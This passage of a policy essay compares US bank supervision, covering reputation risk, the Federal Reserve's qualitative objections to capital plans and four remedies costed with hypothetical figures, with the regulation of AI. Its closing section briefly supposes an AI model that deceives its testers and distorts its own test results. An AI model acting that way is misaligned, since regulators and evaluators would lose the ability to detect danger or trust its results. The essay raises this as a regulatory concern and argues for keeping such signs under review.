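One could suspect the regulators of the same thing. President Trump ordered them in August 2025 to remove the factor. The rule leaves banks free to choose their customers, yet the OCC investigated the nine largest national banks over such choices. *OCC Debanking Report Signals Ongoing Fair Access Scrutiny* (Afsous, Claydon and Olman-Pal, 2026) describes the investigation, whose findings the OCC published in October 2026. *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (Compliance Week,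 2026) says experts saw political motives in the OCC's report. Even if the motive for abolishing the factor was political, the agencies' criticisms of it could still be right.

### The power to reject a capital plan

The Federal Reserve once had a more severe qualitative power. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began reviewing the largest banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks every year. It calculated whether each bank would have enough capital left after a hypothetical deep recession. It also judged how well each bank identified its risks, projected its losses and supervised its own planning. The Federal Reserve could block a bank's planned payouts if it failed this judgement, even if it passed the numerical test.

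From 2014 to 2018 the Federal Reserve made nine qualitative objections, against five companies. The US arms of Santander and Deutsche Bank failed three times each, and Citigroup and the US arms of HSBC and Royal Bank of Scotland failed once each. Citigroup had enough capital in the 2014 test, but the Federal Reserve doubted that the company could project losses in parts of its global business.

Banks complained that they could not tell what standard they had to meet. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough for outsiders to fully understand how it assessed the plans or why it rejected some of them.

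In March 2019 the Federal Reserve said it would stop making qualitative objections to most banks' plans because the banks had become better at planning. This removed a public penalty, but the Federal Reserve continued to assess the banks' planning through ordinary supervision. That process is confidential, so outsiders could see even less of the judgement than before.

### Four remedies

Regulators who distrust a qualitative factor can do more than keep it or abolish it.

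| Remedy | Main defect it cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Require a stated path to loss | Ambiguity | An official can describe a path that is plausible but is not the real reason |
| Publish criteria and anonymised decisions | Opacity | Outsiders may detect unfair treatment but cannot reverse it |
| Allow an appeal | Mistakes and noise in single decisions | Reviewers may share the agency's bias |
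| Abolish the factor | Use of that factor as a pretext | Officials can make the same judgement under another name, and may lose real warnings |

The OCC and FDIC adopted a version of the first remedy for bank supervision as a whole in August 2026. Unless a bank has broken a banking law, examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only for imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. They must rely on objective facts and sound reasoning, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). They can still mention smaller weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which warn the bank but do not oblige it to act. Examiners must still judge what harm or risk is "material" and what could "reasonably" be expected.

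Publishing decisions helps outsiders compare similar cases. Suppose an agency publishes 80 anonymised decisions about banks that each depend on one industry for a fifth of their deposits. If it criticised 30 of the 40 banks that served politically unpopular industries but only ten of the other 40, it would have to explain the difference. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution would go further and publish every bank's CAMELS ratings. That would expose inconsistent grading, but a poor rating could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which anonymised decisions would be less likely to do.

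In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to change the numerical side of its capital reviews, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year, which addresses their opacity, and average banks' results over two years, which reduces the noise in a single year's result.

Appeals are useful when one examiner has misread the facts. Since 1994, federal law has required banking agencies to provide an internal appeal, and a bank could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its objection to a capital plan. But a bank may be reluctant to challenge an agency that will examine it again next year. An appeal over reputation risk also does nothing for the customer whose account the bank has closed, because the customer was not a party to the examiner's decision.

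Abolition is the only one of the four that stops examiners from citing the factor, but they can still act on it. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, who wanted a stricter rule, told American Banker that an examiner who disliked a bank's cryptocurrency client could instead complain of customer concentration, compliance exposure or unstable funding. Brian Knight of the Alliance Defending Freedom replied that courts at least have a regulation to enforce.

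The OCC and FDIC expected evasion of their ban, so their rule also forbids using money-laundering concerns as a pretext for reputation risk. To detect pretexts, the agencies will look for poorly supported reasons, unequal treatment of similar cases, and measures so broad that financial risk is unlikely to explain them. They therefore still have to judge motives, even though they abolished the factor.

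The agencies rejected clearer standards partly because nobody had proposed workable ones, and partly because they saw no clear link between reputation risk and financial harm. The second reason matters more. Suppose examiners make 100 criticisms based on reputation. Five each prevent a $20 million loss that no other risk category would have caught, and 95 each cost a bank $2 million in lost business. Suppose also that requiring examiners to show how a reputation problem could lead to a financial loss would eliminate 80 of the 95 harmful criticisms and one of the five useful ones.

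| Choice | Losses prevented | Business lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the factor | $100 million | $190 million | −$90 million |
| Require a path to loss | $80 million | $30 million | +$50 million |
| Abolish the factor | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Narrowing the factor is best here. But if examiners would have caught all five losses under other headings, the factor prevents no additional losses and removing it is best. The OCC's failure statistics suggest that reputation risk is closer to this second case, although they don't cover losses that banks survive.

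### How far the comparison extends to AI

Requiring officials to show a path to harm would work much the same way for AI as for banks, since they could no longer rely on a bare claim that a developer is untrustworthy. They could also relabel a forbidden reason just as easily. If a government forbade its buyers to consider a developer's politics, a hostile buyer could still cite doubts about continuity of supply.

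The argument for abolition is much harder to apply to AI. Hundreds of US banks failed in the years after 2008, so the OCC could compare its ratings with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophes. A regulator that removed every factor that has no record of predicting them would have to stop considering a model's tendency to deceive its testers, and would also lose most numerical thresholds. Regulators could run a similar test for smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud committed with AI, because they could collect enough cases.

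Bank examiners also have overlapping measures of risk, so one who ignores a scandal may still notice that deposits are falling. An AI regulator that ignored signs of deception might have no other way to detect the danger, since a deceptive model could also distort its test results. Removing a factor is easier to defend when the factor has no plausible path to harm, as with a developer's criticism of the officials assessing it.
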